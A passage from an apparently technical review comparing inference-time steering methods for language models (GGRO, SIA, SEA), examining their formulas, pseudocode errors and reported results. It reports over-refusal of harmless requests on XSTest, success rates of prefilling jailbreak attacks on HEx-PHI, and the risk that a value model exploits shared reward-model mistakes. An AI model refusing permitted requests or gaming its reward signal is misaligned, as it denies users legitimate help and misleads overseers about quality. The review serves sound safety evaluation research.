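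The search can also add unlikely tokens one at a time. Suppose a good answer needs a token with a probability of 0.5% at one position. Best-of-64 has a 27% chance of producing it at least once. If the answer needs two such tokens at different positions, the chance that at least one of the 64 samples contains both is about 0.16%. GGRO can find one, keep it, and look for the other later, as long as the gradient points to each in turn. Choosing among segments would give part of this advantage even without a gradient, because the search could still find the two tokens separately.

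However, the reward model has to score unfinished responses. In the example, the previous segment ended mid-sentence, at "is", so the reward model had to compare sentence fragments. Lin and Zhang rely on earlier evidence that splitting text by entropy usually gives meaningful segments and that rewards for such segments correlate strongly with the final reward.

In the printed pseudocode, the base model generates tokens only while the entropy is below the threshold, but every segment after the first starts at a position where the entropy is above it. Followed literally, the pseudocode would stop the model before it generated any tokens in those segments, so a working program presumably generates at least one token before checking the entropy.

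The pseudocode also retries the start of the response, even when entropy there is low. This exception to the entropy rule could matter for safety because the first words often determine whether a model refuses a harmful request.

### The direction of the gradient

The formula for the nudging token seems to point the wrong way. Let $a$ be the current token at position $t$, and $g_{t,v}$ the derivative of the reward for token $v$ at that position. As the preprint prints it, the rule is equivalent to

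$$n_t = \arg\max_{v}\, \exp\big(-g_{t,v}\,(1 - e_{a,v})\big)$$

where $e_{a,v}$ is 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. Because of the minus sign, the rule favours tokens with negative derivatives. The first-order estimate of the gain from replacing $a$ with $v$ is $g_{t,v} - g_{t,a}$, which is largest for the token with the most positive derivative. The printed rule therefore picks the token that should lower the reward the most, or keeps the current token if every alternative has a positive derivative.

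In the earlier wine example, the current token is "Yes" and the derivatives for the three answers are 0, 1 and 2. The minus sign in the printed rule makes the exponents 0, −1 and −2, so the program keeps "Yes". Without it, the exponents equal the derivatives, and the program chooses "No".

The minus sign probably comes from mixing two conventions. Pynadath and Zhang's formula moves towards higher values of $f$, which are better in their method. Lin and Zhang call $f$ an energy, which is usually low for good text, and set it to the negative of the reward. But they keep the original formula, which moves towards higher $f$ and therefore lower reward. The derivation in their appendix also moves towards higher values of the function. Setting $f$ equal to the reward would fix the problem.

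Lin and Zhang explain that the gradient of $f$ points towards lower reward and so identifies tokens whose replacement would raise the reward. This explanation would make sense for choosing which existing token to remove, but the formula ranks tokens to insert.

The experiments suggest that the program itself followed the gradient in the helpful direction. On 50 prompts from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the segments that GGRO proposed had a higher average reward than segments sampled from the base model. Removing the gradient also made results worse. Both findings would be surprising if the program systematically chose harmful tokens.

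They don't settle the matter, though. The reward comparison was between greedily decoded segments and random samples, which could account for some of the difference. Even with the wrong sign, the gradient would add variety to the candidates, and the program could always choose the version without a nudging token. Lin and Zhang link to a code repository, and the sign used there would show whether the error is only in the paper.

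### Where the 25 candidates come from

It is also unclear how the shortlist of 25 candidates is chosen. Lin and Zhang describe it as the top 25 tokens under the gradient formula, but this shortlist would have no effect, because the best of the top 25 is already the best in the whole vocabulary. They also write that a larger shortlist dilutes the gradient signal, which makes little sense if the gradient ranks the tokens.

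The GGRO paper says it follows Pynadath and Zhang, whose method restricts the choice to the 250 tokens that the language model ranks highest. In their experiments, shortlists of 100 to 250 tokens worked fairly well, while larger ones weakened control and smaller ones left too few options. So GGRO's 25 candidates probably also come from the language model.

The set of tokens the gradient can choose from affects fluency. If the shortlist comes from the base model, "not" and "rarely" could qualify as continuations of "Mixing wine with these pills is", but a piece of computer code almost certainly could not. If the gradient is applied to the whole vocabulary, no term in the formula measures whether the chosen token fits the sentence.

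### What else keeps the text stable

GGRO differs from SEA in more than sparsity. GGRO inserts one actual token at a time and has the base model write the words that follow, which makes clashes such as "Los York" unlikely. It also scores the rewritten segment before accepting it, so a wrong gradient estimate does little harm unless the reward model also scores the text incorrectly.

A method could use all of these safeguards and still consider every position. Wang and colleagues do something close to this: they test a changed token by having the base model write a new continuation. GGRO's advantage over SEA therefore doesn't show how much sparsity contributes.

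GGRO protects fluency less than DAB in one respect, because it puts the chosen token directly into the response, whereas DAB uses its bias token only as a hint. The base model can adapt the words after GGRO's token to fit it, but can't change the word before it.

Always choosing the top-ranked token is another safeguard. In Lin and Zhang's ablation, it did better on all three tests than sampling from the gradient-based distribution.

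| Choice of nudging token | Successful attacks on HEx-PHI | ARC-Challenge accuracy | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked token | 26.0% | 95% | 54.0% |
| Random draw | 29.7% | 89% | 53.3% |

*Results from Lin and Zhang with an 8B Llama model. Lower is better for HEx-PHI.*

On ARC-Challenge, random draws scored 89%, below the 93% reached without the gradient. That four-point gap could be due to chance, since the test used only 100 questions, but random draws also scored six points below the full method, which fits Lin and Zhang's view that reward gradients are too noisy to sample from directly.

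Alternatively, the draws may have been too random. Pynadath and Zhang divide the gradient by a temperature of 0.1 before sampling, but Lin and Zhang's printed rule for GGRO has no temperature, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. If two candidates' derivatives differ by 0.1, the better one is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at a temperature of 0.1 but only 1.1 times as likely at a temperature of 1, which gives them nearly equal chances. Testing a range of temperatures would show whether the gradient was too noisy or the sampling too random.

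### Results on safety, helpfulness and reasoning

In the main experiments, Lin and Zhang steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an 8B reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The responses were much longer than those in DAB's sentiment and toxicity tests, which had 50 tokens or fewer. The limits were 128 tokens for helpfulness, 256 for safety and 1,024 for reasoning. The safety test combines harmful requests from HEx-PHI with the prefilling attack described earlier, while XSTest measures refusals of harmless requests.

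| Test | Unsteered | Best-of-64 | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, successful attacks (lower is better) | 54.0% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| XSTest, refusals of harmless requests (lower is better) | 6.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness score out of 10 | 8.03 | 8.67 | 8.75 |
| ARC-Challenge, accuracy | 84.0% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, accuracy | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

*Main results with the 8B model, from Lin and Zhang.*

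The clearest gain is in safety. GGRO cut successful attacks to less than half the unsteered rate and beat best-of-64 by 8.1 percentage points. Across four runs, the standard deviations were 0.8 points for GGRO and 1.4 for best-of-64, so the gap is much larger than the variation between runs.

GGRO also refused 3.6% of harmless requests, fewer than the unsteered model but nine times as many as best-of-64. Lin and Zhang looked at requests that GGRO refused and best-of-64 answered, and found that many were for private information about fictional characters, such as Minnie Mouse's home address. They consider these refusals a minor drawback compared with the reduction in successful attacks. Their test identifies refusals by common opening phrases, so it could miss a refusal in unusual wording.

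GGRO and best-of-64 performed almost equally well on helpfulness. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared their responses in pairs, GGRO won 45.3% of comparisons and lost 44.7%. Against the unsteered model, it won 57.3% and lost 30.0%. None of the main tests measured fluency separately.

GGRO scored about ten points higher than the unsteered model on each reasoning test, but its leads over best-of-64 are small: one or two correct answers out of 100 questions on ARC-Challenge, and about three out of 210 on MMLU-Pro. Rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects complete responses according to their rewards, came even closer to GGRO on MMLU-Pro, at 53.2%.

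Lin and Zhang repeated the HEx-PHI and reasoning tests with four random seeds, but GGRO's algorithm, as printed, has no random step. It is therefore unclear what varied between GGRO's runs, or how much of the uncertainty the reported standard deviations capture.

Gains were smaller with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and a 3B reward model:

| Test | Unsteered | Best-of-64 | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, successful attacks (lower is better) | 67.8% | 65.9% | 59.4% |
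| XSTest, refusals of harmless requests (lower is better) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness score out of 10 | 7.66 | 8.11 | 8.11 |
| ARC-Challenge, accuracy | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, accuracy | 39.5% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

*Results with the 3B model, from Lin and Zhang.*

GGRO still had the lowest rate of successful attacks, but CARDS, which samples segments without gradients, was close behind at 60.5%. On ARC-Challenge, chunk-level beam search reached 87.5%, better than GGRO. Lin and Zhang conclude that their method benefits from larger models. But the smaller base model also had a weaker reward model, and GGRO depends on the reward model for its gradients and for choosing among segments. Separating their effects would require a test that changed only one of the two models.

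Lin and Zhang presented GGRO at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, so other groups have had little time to replicate it. Lin and Zhang ran the tests on further models and baselines themselves. With Qwen3-8B and a reward model from the same family, they lowered the entropy threshold to 1.0 and used the first 100 HEx-PHI requests. GGRO reduced successful attacks from 25% to 11%, while best-of-64 reduced them to 14%.

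Lin and Zhang also compared GGRO with DARWIN, a 2025 method that uses rewards to search among several partial responses. With the 8B Llama model and the same 100 requests, attacks succeeded 22% of the time against GGRO and 45% against DARWIN. But in a separate test of entropy thresholds, with the same models and requests, attacks against GGRO succeeded 26% of the time at the usual threshold and at least 25% at every threshold tested. They do not explain the four-point difference, which is larger than GGRO's lead over best-of-64 on Qwen3-8B.

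## The case for steering a few positions without gradients

GGRO uses entropy to decide where to intervene and a gradient to decide which token to insert. Hu and colleagues' method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), also intervenes at uncertain positions, but it scores ten candidate tokens directly instead of using a gradient. It leaves the model's distribution unchanged elsewhere. Hu and colleagues argue that only some positions have much effect on the quality of a response, and that steering the rest wastes computation and adds noise.

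### How SIA steers a position

SIA needs a value model, $V(x, y_{\le t})$, which scores a partial response according to the reward it is likely to lead to. With a steering strength $\alpha$ (Hu and colleagues' $\beta$) and an entropy threshold $h$, the rule is

$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{Z_t}\, \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\big(\alpha\, V(x, y_{\le t})\big) & \text{if } H_t > h \\ \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

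At each position, the base model computes its next-token distribution and the program checks the entropy. If the entropy is above the threshold, the value model scores the text with each of the base model's top ten tokens appended. The program then uses these scores to reweight the ten probabilities and draws a token. The normaliser $Z_t$ is easy to compute because it sums over only ten candidates.

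In the wine example, the original distribution has an entropy of 0.83. SIA works best with a threshold of about 1.0, so it would not change this position. At a temperature of 2, the entropy rises to 1.02, so SIA would intervene. With values of 0, 1 and 2 for the three answers and $\alpha = 1$, the probability of "Yes" would fall from 0.506 to 0.186 and that of "No" would rise from 0.186 to 0.506.

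SIA's value model takes only actual tokens as input, so SIA avoids soft tokens and first-order estimates. But SIA keeps whatever token it draws, whereas GGRO generates several versions of a segment and keeps the best. SIA therefore depends heavily on how well its value model scores unfinished text.

### Why unfinished responses are hard to score

ARGS uses almost the same formula at every position, but with an ordinary reward model instead of a value model. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model trained only on complete responses can give partial ones any score, because the training loss only compares scores for finished text. A reward model could score every partial response as 0 and still fit the training data perfectly. ARGS would then leave the base model's distribution unchanged until the last token,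 when steering can do little good.

Real reward models do better than that, because a network that can judge whole responses can usually judge their beginnings to some extent. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) measured this on 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, scoring responses from an 8B Llama model after each fixed-size block of tokens. The correlation with the final reward was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Partial scores were least reliable near the start, where the first few words often determine whether the model answers or refuses. A high correlation across prompts also doesn't guarantee that the reward model can rank ten possible next words for the same prompt, which token-level steering requires.

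One remedy is to train the reward model on partial responses. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in each preference pair to the same length and trained a reward model to prefer the beginning of the winning response. On English-to-German translation, greedy decoding scored 31.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. ARGS scored 29.4 and the prefix-trained model scored 33.2, but each figure had an error of about 3.5 points, so the differences could be due to chance.

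On summarisation, the prefix-trained model reached an average reward of 2.06 with greedy decoding, against 1.57 for ARGS. On HH-RLHF dialogue, the two methods tied at −0.97. Controlled decoding, which trains a value model on continuations sampled from the base model, did worse than ARGS on both tasks. Training a model for partial responses therefore does not guarantee better guidance than using a reward model outside its training conditions.

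### Training the value model

Hu and colleagues trained their value models on about 157,000 responses to safety and general-purpose prompts. An 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored each complete response, and the value model learned to spread that score over the response's prefixes (the partial responses ending at each token). Training took a few hours on one processor for each model size. The same value model could steer both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned version of a language model.

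The obvious loss function makes every prefix predict the final reward. Writing $V_t$ for the value after token $t$ and $R$ for the reward of the complete response, it is

$$L_{\text{every}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t - R)^2$$

Hu and colleagues prefer a loss that constrains only the average:

$$L_{\text{average}} = \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t - R\Big)^2$$

The two losses differ by the variance of the values within the response. With $\bar{V}$ for their average,

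$$L_{\text{every}} = L_{\text{average}} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t - \bar{V})^2$$

Suppose a response opens with sound advice, ends with a dangerous suggestion and has a final reward of 0. If a value model assigns 3 to the opening, 0 to the middle and −3 to the end, the average is 0, so $L_{\text{average}}$ is 0. But $L_{\text{every}}$ is 6, because it penalises the model for rating the good opening higher than the bad ending.

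With unlimited data, the every-prefix loss would still give sensible values, because each prefix would appear before many different endings and the best prediction would be its average final reward. In 157,000 responses, though, few long prefixes appear more than once, so most are labeled with the reward of a single ending.

The average loss also has a weakness. Values of 3, 0 and −3 fit the example perfectly, but so do −3, 0 and 3, which would steer the model towards the dangerous ending. Rashid and colleagues identified a similar problem in reward models trained on complete responses. The main protection is that one network has to fit all the responses, so it can't learn a separate pattern for each.

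In the current version of Hu and colleagues' paper, steering Qwen3-1.7B at every position gave an average reward of 5.53 with the average loss and 3.13 with the every-prefix loss on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday instructions. The average loss allows larger differences between neighbouring values, so it may also steer more strongly at the same $\alpha$. Tuning $\alpha$ separately for each loss would show how much of the gain comes from better values.

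#### What a value should predict

Even a perfectly trained value model needs a definition of a good prefix. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, while another always leads to 4. A value model that predicts the expected reward gives the first prefix 0 and the second 4, so it scores the second higher even though the best response begins with the first.

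They treat this as an error, but whether it is one depends on how the rest is written. The second opening is better on average if the base model writes the rest unaided, but the first can lead to a reward of 6 if the program can also steer the later choice. The target distribution $\pi^*$ also favours the first opening: at $\alpha = 1$, the average of $\exp(r)$ is about 202 for the first and 55 for the second. SIA falls between these cases because it steers later positions only when their entropy is high enough.

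To address this, the 2025 paper defines a prefix's value by its best possible continuation. This suits a program that steers every position, but it could lead a sparse method to favour openings whose best continuation the base model would rarely write. The paper also replaces scoring candidates one at a time with a reward model that scores every possible next token in a single pass. On a summarisation task, this cut the average generation time from 19.4 seconds to 2.99. Faster scoring is therefore an alternative to steering fewer positions as a way to save time.

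### The same number of edits with different scores

Before testing sparsity, Hu and colleagues compared three sources of scores while steering at every position. ARGS used a reward model directly. Transfer Q\* also used a reward model, but first let the language model continue the text from each candidate. The third method used a value model they had trained. They tested the methods on two pretrained models with 100 prompts from each of two sets, and scored the responses with a separate Skywork reward model.

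| Model and test | Unsteered | ARGS | Transfer Q\* | Trained value model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, HEx-PHI | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 13.70 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AlpacaEval | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 4.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, HEx-PHI | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −3.13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AlpacaEval | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −8.87 |

*Average reward when steering every position, from the February 2026 version of Hu and colleagues' paper. The current version gives 5.53 instead of 4.47 for the value model on AlpacaEval with Qwen3-1.7B.*

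On AlpacaEval with Qwen3-1.7B, ARGS lowered the reward by 11.4 points, while the value model raised it by 3.7 in the current version. Both methods steered every position, so the number of edits can't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that dense steering doesn't have to reduce quality, and it suggests that a poor signal caused much of the damage.

However, the compared methods differ in more than how they handle partial text. The value model learned from an 8B reward model, whereas ARGS and Transfer Q\* used reward models matched to the base model's size. The steering weight $\alpha$ may also matter, because scores from this family of reward models often differ by many points, and at $\alpha = 1$ a five-point lead multiplies a token's odds by 148. A smaller weight might have made ARGS less harmful.

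A difference in evaluation could explain why the result also looks inconsistent with the higher rewards that Khanov and colleagues reported for ARGS. They measured reward with the same model that did the steering, while Hu and colleagues used a different one, and a method that scores higher on the reward model used to steer it can still score lower on another.

### Which positions to steer

To find out whether timing matters, Hu and colleagues varied the rule for choosing positions and kept the value model the same. They tried four kinds of rule:

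- The random rule steered each position with a fixed probability.
- The position rule steered only the first tokens of the response.
- The attention rules looked at how far back in the text the model was drawing information, since a long reach can mark the start of a new idea.
- The entropy rules used either the entropy itself or its ratio to the entropy at the previous position.

Adjusting each rule's threshold changed how many positions were steered, from a few to nearly all. The absolute entropy rule reached the highest rewards and improved on the unsteered model across almost the whole range. Random selection did worse in every setting, so steering fewer positions is not enough by itself. Attention rules gave inconsistent gains.

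On HEx-PHI, steering only the first tokens worked nearly as well as the entropy rule when the share of steered positions was small, but the gains soon levelled off as the share grew. On AlpacaEval, larger shares made the results worse. Part of the reason is that uncertain tokens in responses to harmful requests were mostly near the start, where the response first complies or refuses, but were spread more evenly through responses on AlpacaEval.

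The entropy rule does better than the random rule partly because the same push shifts probabilities more where the base model is uncertain. Suppose the value model gives an alternative token a lead of 2 points at $\alpha = 1$. If the base model splits its probability evenly between the two tokens, the alternative rises from 50% to 88%. If the alternative starts at 1%, it rises only to 7%. Steering a confident position therefore usually leaves the token unchanged, as most of AISP's pushes do. So when the two rules steer the same number of positions, the entropy rule changes more of the text. The comparison shows that steering is more efficient at uncertain positions, but not necessarily that changing a word there is more valuable.

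### How many positions, and how strongly

In the main tests, Hu and colleagues steered pretrained and instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using all the prompts in HEx-PHI, AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. In nearly every case, the highest reward came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. When a small value model steered a larger language model, such as a 4B value model with Qwen3-14B, the best share of tokens to steer was often lower still.

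The best entropy threshold was more stable, at about 1.0 across models and tasks. With natural logarithms, this is the entropy of an even choice among about 2.7 tokens. SIA therefore intervenes at lower entropy than GGRO, which uses thresholds of 1.5 and 2.0. The same threshold selects more positions on harmful requests, because the models are more uncertain there. A developer could therefore use one threshold for both safety and helpfulness, and the share of steered tokens would adjust automatically.

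Steering 80% of tokens is barely sparse. The comparison with full steering also slightly favours SIA, because it compares the best result from several shares of steered tokens with a single result at 100%. If results vary by chance, the best of several will tend to look better even when the share makes no difference.

The savings in computation are easier to establish. With ten candidates and a value model as large as the base model, steering every position takes about ten extra forward passes per token, while steering 20% of positions takes about two on average. When steering 20% of positions, SIA roughly matched the reward of best-of-8, which generates eight complete responses. But best-of-8 ranked its responses with the value model instead of the reward model used to train the value model, which may have made it a weaker baseline than usual.

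Hu and colleagues then varied $\alpha$ for three models. When they steered every position, a larger $\alpha$ did not reliably raise the reward, and it caused large drops on AlpacaEval for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. With sparse steering, a larger $\alpha$ could produce higher rewards than full steering. In their most extreme setting, the value model chose among the ten candidates without using the base model's probabilities.

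They attribute the drops to noise in the value model. The February version includes a calculation for positions where all the candidates are equally good, so that steering can only do harm. If each candidate's value has an independent error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, they estimate that steering adds an expected KL divergence of $\alpha^2\sigma^2/2$. For small errors, a fuller calculation gives

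$$\frac{\alpha^2\sigma^2}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_{v}\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2\Big)$$

The factor in brackets is close to 1 when the probability is spread over many tokens, but only 0.02 when one token has 99% and another has 1%. Mild noise therefore does the least harm at confident positions, which SIA skips, and more harm at positions with many interchangeable words, which SIA steers because their entropy is high. So the published calculation doesn't explain why an entropy rule in particular should help.

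Strong steering changes this. Suppose the value model wrongly gives the 1% token a lead of 1.5 points. The token's probability rises to about 4% at $\alpha = 1$, but to about 80% at $\alpha = 4$. An entropy threshold protects these positions however strong the steering is, which would explain why a larger $\alpha$ can help sparse steering but hurt dense steering.

Measurements of average entropy fit this explanation. Moderate steering lowered entropy, meaning the language model became more certain as it wrote, but entropy rose again when steering covered too many positions or was too strong. Hu and colleagues think excessive steering overwrites choices the model was already confident about. However, low entropy alone is not a sign of quality, because as $\alpha$ increased from 0.5 to 4, entropy kept falling while the reward often levelled off or dropped.

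### How far the scores can be trusted

Most of these results depend on one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. It belongs to the same family as the reward model that supplied the training scores, and the value models for Llama also started from Skywork reward models. Hu and colleagues call it independent because they did not use it to train the value model or steer the text, but reward models from one family may share mistakes that a value model could learn to exploit.

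As a check, they had GPT-4o rate responses from 1 to 10 on 100 prompts from each set.

| Pretrained model and test | Unsteered | Every position | SIA | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, HEx-PHI | −10.27 (3.27) | 12.86 (8.11) | 12.66 (8.17) | 7.52 (5.61) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AlpacaEval | 2.55 (6.66) | 4.16 (6.89) | 6.20 (6.97) | 4.20 (6.95) |
| Qwen3-4B, HEx-PHI | 3.67 (6.63) | 15.95 (9.56) | 15.45 (9.34) | 17.92 (8.84) |
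| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 2.39 (7.17) | 9.70 (7.18) | 11.07 (7.69) | 10.06 (7.62) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HEx-PHI | −23.34 (1.53) | 1.34 (5.49) | 0.95 (5.33) | 4.14 (9.04) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval | −12.50 (3.99) | 1.54 (6.09) | 1.37 (6.25) | 11.06 (7.37) |

*Average reward, with GPT-4o's average rating in brackets, from Hu and colleagues.*

GPT-4o's ratings confirm that steering made the responses much safer, but they are weaker evidence that sparse steering is better than dense steering. SIA had a lower reward than dense steering in four of the six comparisons and a higher GPT-4o rating in four, mostly by small margins. Its clearest lead was on AlpacaEval with Qwen3-4B, where dense steering raised the reward by 7.3 points but barely changed GPT-4o's rating, while SIA raised both.

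Neither score measures fluency separately. GPT-4o's instructions covered harmlessness, helpfulness, accuracy, depth and similar qualities, and Hu and colleagues did not measure perplexity, grammar or repetition in the steered text, so they have only indirect evidence for their claim that sparse steering preserves fluency.

In the published examples, dense steering usually produced readable text with other faults. When asked who first refused to give up her bus seat during the US civil rights movement, the densely steered Qwen3-1.7B wrote a grammatical paragraph about a man in Memphis in 1961. With SIA, the same model named Rosa Parks. When asked which Americans had won the Nobel Prize for Economics, the densely steered Llama 3.2 1B replied with another question.

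Hu and colleagues measured the fluency of unsteered models. On AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA, 17% to 21% of three-word sequences in the pretrained Llama models' responses were repetitions, compared with 3% to 7% for Qwen3. The Llama models also used less varied wording and copied more from the prompt. SIA chooses among a model's own top ten tokens and leaves many positions alone, so it has limited ability to repair weak writing. With 20% to 40% of tokens steered, pretrained Qwen3 models matched their instruction-tuned versions on most tests. The pretrained Llama models did not match theirs on helpfulness or truthfulness. Hu and colleagues report that the Llama models caught up on safety, but in the GPT-4o check the steered 3B model scored 5.33 on HEx-PHI, far below the instruction-tuned version's 9.04.

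The entropy rule can also miss a confident mistake. If a model gives a dangerous "Yes" a probability of 95% and nearly all the rest goes to one or two other tokens, the entropy is at most about 0.3 and SIA won't intervene. Like GGRO, SIA also doesn't intervene when the model is evenly split between "Yes" and "No". Hu and colleagues describe entropy as a coarse guide and suggest combining it with measures of meaning, so that a choice between two opposite answers counts for more than a choice among ten synonyms.

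SIA can raise rewards substantially by intervening at a few positions, without computing a gradient. But Hu and colleagues did not compare it with GGRO, SEA or any other gradient method. SIA considers only the base model's top ten tokens, so it can't insert a good token that ranks lower. It also needs a value model trained in advance, whereas GGRO can use an existing reward model.

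## Whether fluency depends on how many positions are edited

The case for sparse methods rests partly on the claim that editing every position damages text. But SEA, the dense method that Lin and Zhang criticise, differs from GGRO and SIA in more than the number of its edits. It revises the logits of a whole draft at once instead of choosing one token during ordinary decoding. Its edits may also be stronger, and many of them fall where the base model was already confident. Editing fewer positions would help if the number of edits causes the damage, but if their strength causes it, weaker edits at every position might work just as well.

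### SEA's conflicting results

Lin and Zhang ran SEA on both of the Llama models that they used to test GGRO.

| Test | 8B unsteered | 8B with SEA | 3B unsteered | 3B with SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, successful attacks (lower is better) | 54.0% | 42.2% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| XSTest, refusals of harmless requests (lower is better) | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness score out of 10 | 8.03 | 7.34 | 7.66 | 6.89 |
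| ARC-Challenge, accuracy | 84.0% | 87.8% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, accuracy | 44.1% | 49.9% | 39.5% | 30.7% |

*SEA's results in Lin and Zhang's tests.*

SEA improved every result except helpfulness on the 8B model, but only the attack rate on the 3B model. The two models differ most on MMLU-Pro, where SEA gained about 12 correct answers out of 210 on the 8B model and lost about 18 on the 3B model. Both changes are several times larger than the standard deviations across runs, which were 1.5 points or less.

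SEA edits every position on both models, so the number of edits alone can't explain why accuracy rose on one and fell on the other. Lin and Zhang point to SEA's last step, in which the base model rewrites the edited text. A 3B model is worse at rewriting than an 8B model, so it may repair less of the damage. This is plausible, but they did not score the text before the rewrite, so their results don't show how much damage there was to repair.

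The tests also differ in how much bad prose lowers the score. On MMLU-Pro, the model had to finish with its answer in a fixed format, and only that answer counted, so a response with a garbled sentence could still be correct. On HH-RLHF, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the whole response, so clumsy wording could lower the score. SEA might therefore have improved the 8B model's answers while making its prose worse. On the 3B model, the prose might have been damaged enough to disrupt the reasoning as well.

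The helpfulness score can't confirm this, because Gemini's instructions didn't mention fluency. Gemini was also asked not to lower the score if a response stopped abruptly, which is one of the faults SEA's rewrite is supposed to fix. Lin and Zhang report no perplexity, repetition score or grammar rating for any method. They describe SEA's text as incoherent, which may be accurate, but they give no figure for how often the problem occurred.

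Yuan and colleagues found the opposite effect on helpfulness. With an 8B base model, they report an HH-RLHF win rate of 83% for SEA and 67% for the unsteered model. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Lin and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Mostly Llama models trained only on example responses, from 1B to 8B | Instruction-tuned Llama models, 3B and 8B |
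| Reward model | GRM, 3B, in the main tests | Skywork, 8B, for the larger model; GRM, 3B, for the smaller one |
| Safety test | AdvBench requests, scored by a Longformer classifier | HEx-PHI requests with a harmful opening, scored by Llama Guard 3 |
| Helpfulness test | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Score from 1 to 10 on 150 HH-RLHF prompts |
| Reasoning tests | GSM8K and MATH | ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro |

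Differences between the starting models may explain part of the disagreement. An instruction-tuned 8B model already scored 8.03 out of 10, so an edit had less room to raise the score than to lower it. But SEA doesn't always fail on such models. Yuan and colleagues also tested it on a 13B Llama 2 chat model, where it raised GSM8K accuracy from 32% to 55%.

Neither a small language model nor a weak reward model is enough to explain why SEA fails. Lin and Zhang describe GRM, the 3B reward model, as less powerful than the Skywork one, but Yuan and colleagues used GRM in their main tests, including those in which SEA raised the accuracy of an instruction-tuned 1B model.

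Differences in set-up may matter more. Both groups used a step size of 0.1 for safety and 0.01 for reasoning, but Yuan and colleagues ran four chains of updates in parallel. With one chain instead of four, the 1B base model's share of harmful responses rose from 5.58% to 13.65%, and its share of truthful answers fell from 78% to 69%. Lin and Zhang do not give the number of chains or the size of SEA's top-k mask.

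Judging by their memory figures, they may have run SEA with a single chain. In their safety test, SEA used about 6 gigabytes more than rejection sampling, while in Yuan and colleagues' tests, going from one chain to four added about 14 gigabytes on each of two processors. The two programs may manage memory differently, so this is only a clue. If they did use a single chain, some of SEA's poor results could come from running a weaker version of the method.

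### Broken sentences in SEA's published samples

The clearest evidence that SEA damages fluency comes from its own paper. The five samples that Yuan and colleagues published are two refusals of harmful requests and three answers to TruthfulQA questions. The refusals are easy to read, but all three answers contain errors.

The answer about CERN omits "as" after "known" in the phrase "the major scientific event known the discovery of the Higgs boson particle". Another answer recommends broomsticks "for other household, cleaning or yard cleaning tools". Yuan and colleagues praise the broomstick answer as comprehensive and engaging, so even someone who reads the whole text can focus on its content and overlook its grammar.

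The paper doesn't state whether the samples come from before or after the rewrite, but it presents them as SEA's responses, so they probably come from the full pipeline. If so, the rewrite, which is meant to improve fluency, didn't remove the errors. The unsteered models answered the same questions without these errors, which suggests that the edits introduced them.

Two of the faulty answers came from the 8B base model, so the problem isn't limited to very small models. The refusals may be more fluent because they rely on stock phrases, while a factual answer needs specific words in a specific order. Five selected examples can't establish either point. They also don't show how often SEA produces a broken sentence, or whether the same kind of edit at fewer positions would have caused fewer errors.

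### What SEA's ablations leave unmeasured

Yuan and colleagues removed parts of SEA one at a time on the 1B base model, with four chains and with one.

| Version of SEA | Harmful responses, four chains | Harmful responses, one chain | Truthful answers, four chains | Truthful answers, one chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.58% | 13.65% | 78% | 69% |
| Start from random logits | 4.04% | 11.73% | 70% | 70% |
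| No reward term | 19.62% | 31.15% | 70% | 72% |
| No base-model term | 12.69% | 25.38% | 71% | 76% |
| No noise | 6.73% | 17.31% | 75% | 71% |

*AdvBench and TruthfulQA results from Yuan and colleagues. The unsteered model gave harmful responses to 65.96% of requests and truthful answers to 59% of questions.*

Without the base-model term, harmful responses more than doubled with four chains and nearly doubled with one. The classifier judged only whether a response was harmful, so these increases don't show whether SEA needs the term to stay fluent.

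The truthfulness results are also inconsistent. Removing the base-model term lowered the share of truthful answers by seven percentage points with four chains and raised it by seven with one chain. Each test used 100 questions, so chance could account for either change.

Even if these tests scored fluency directly, they would not show how the number of edited positions affects it, because every version of SEA updates all positions. Every version presumably also keeps the top-k mask and the final rewrite, which could repair broken text before anyone scores it.

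The version without a reward term had no information about which responses people prefer, but with one chain it still cut harmful responses from 65.96% to 31.15%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the noisy updates, which explore more of the possible responses. The rewrite could also be responsible, because a model given a partly garbled harmful draft may turn it into something milder. Applying the rewrite to unedited drafts would show how much it changes by itself.

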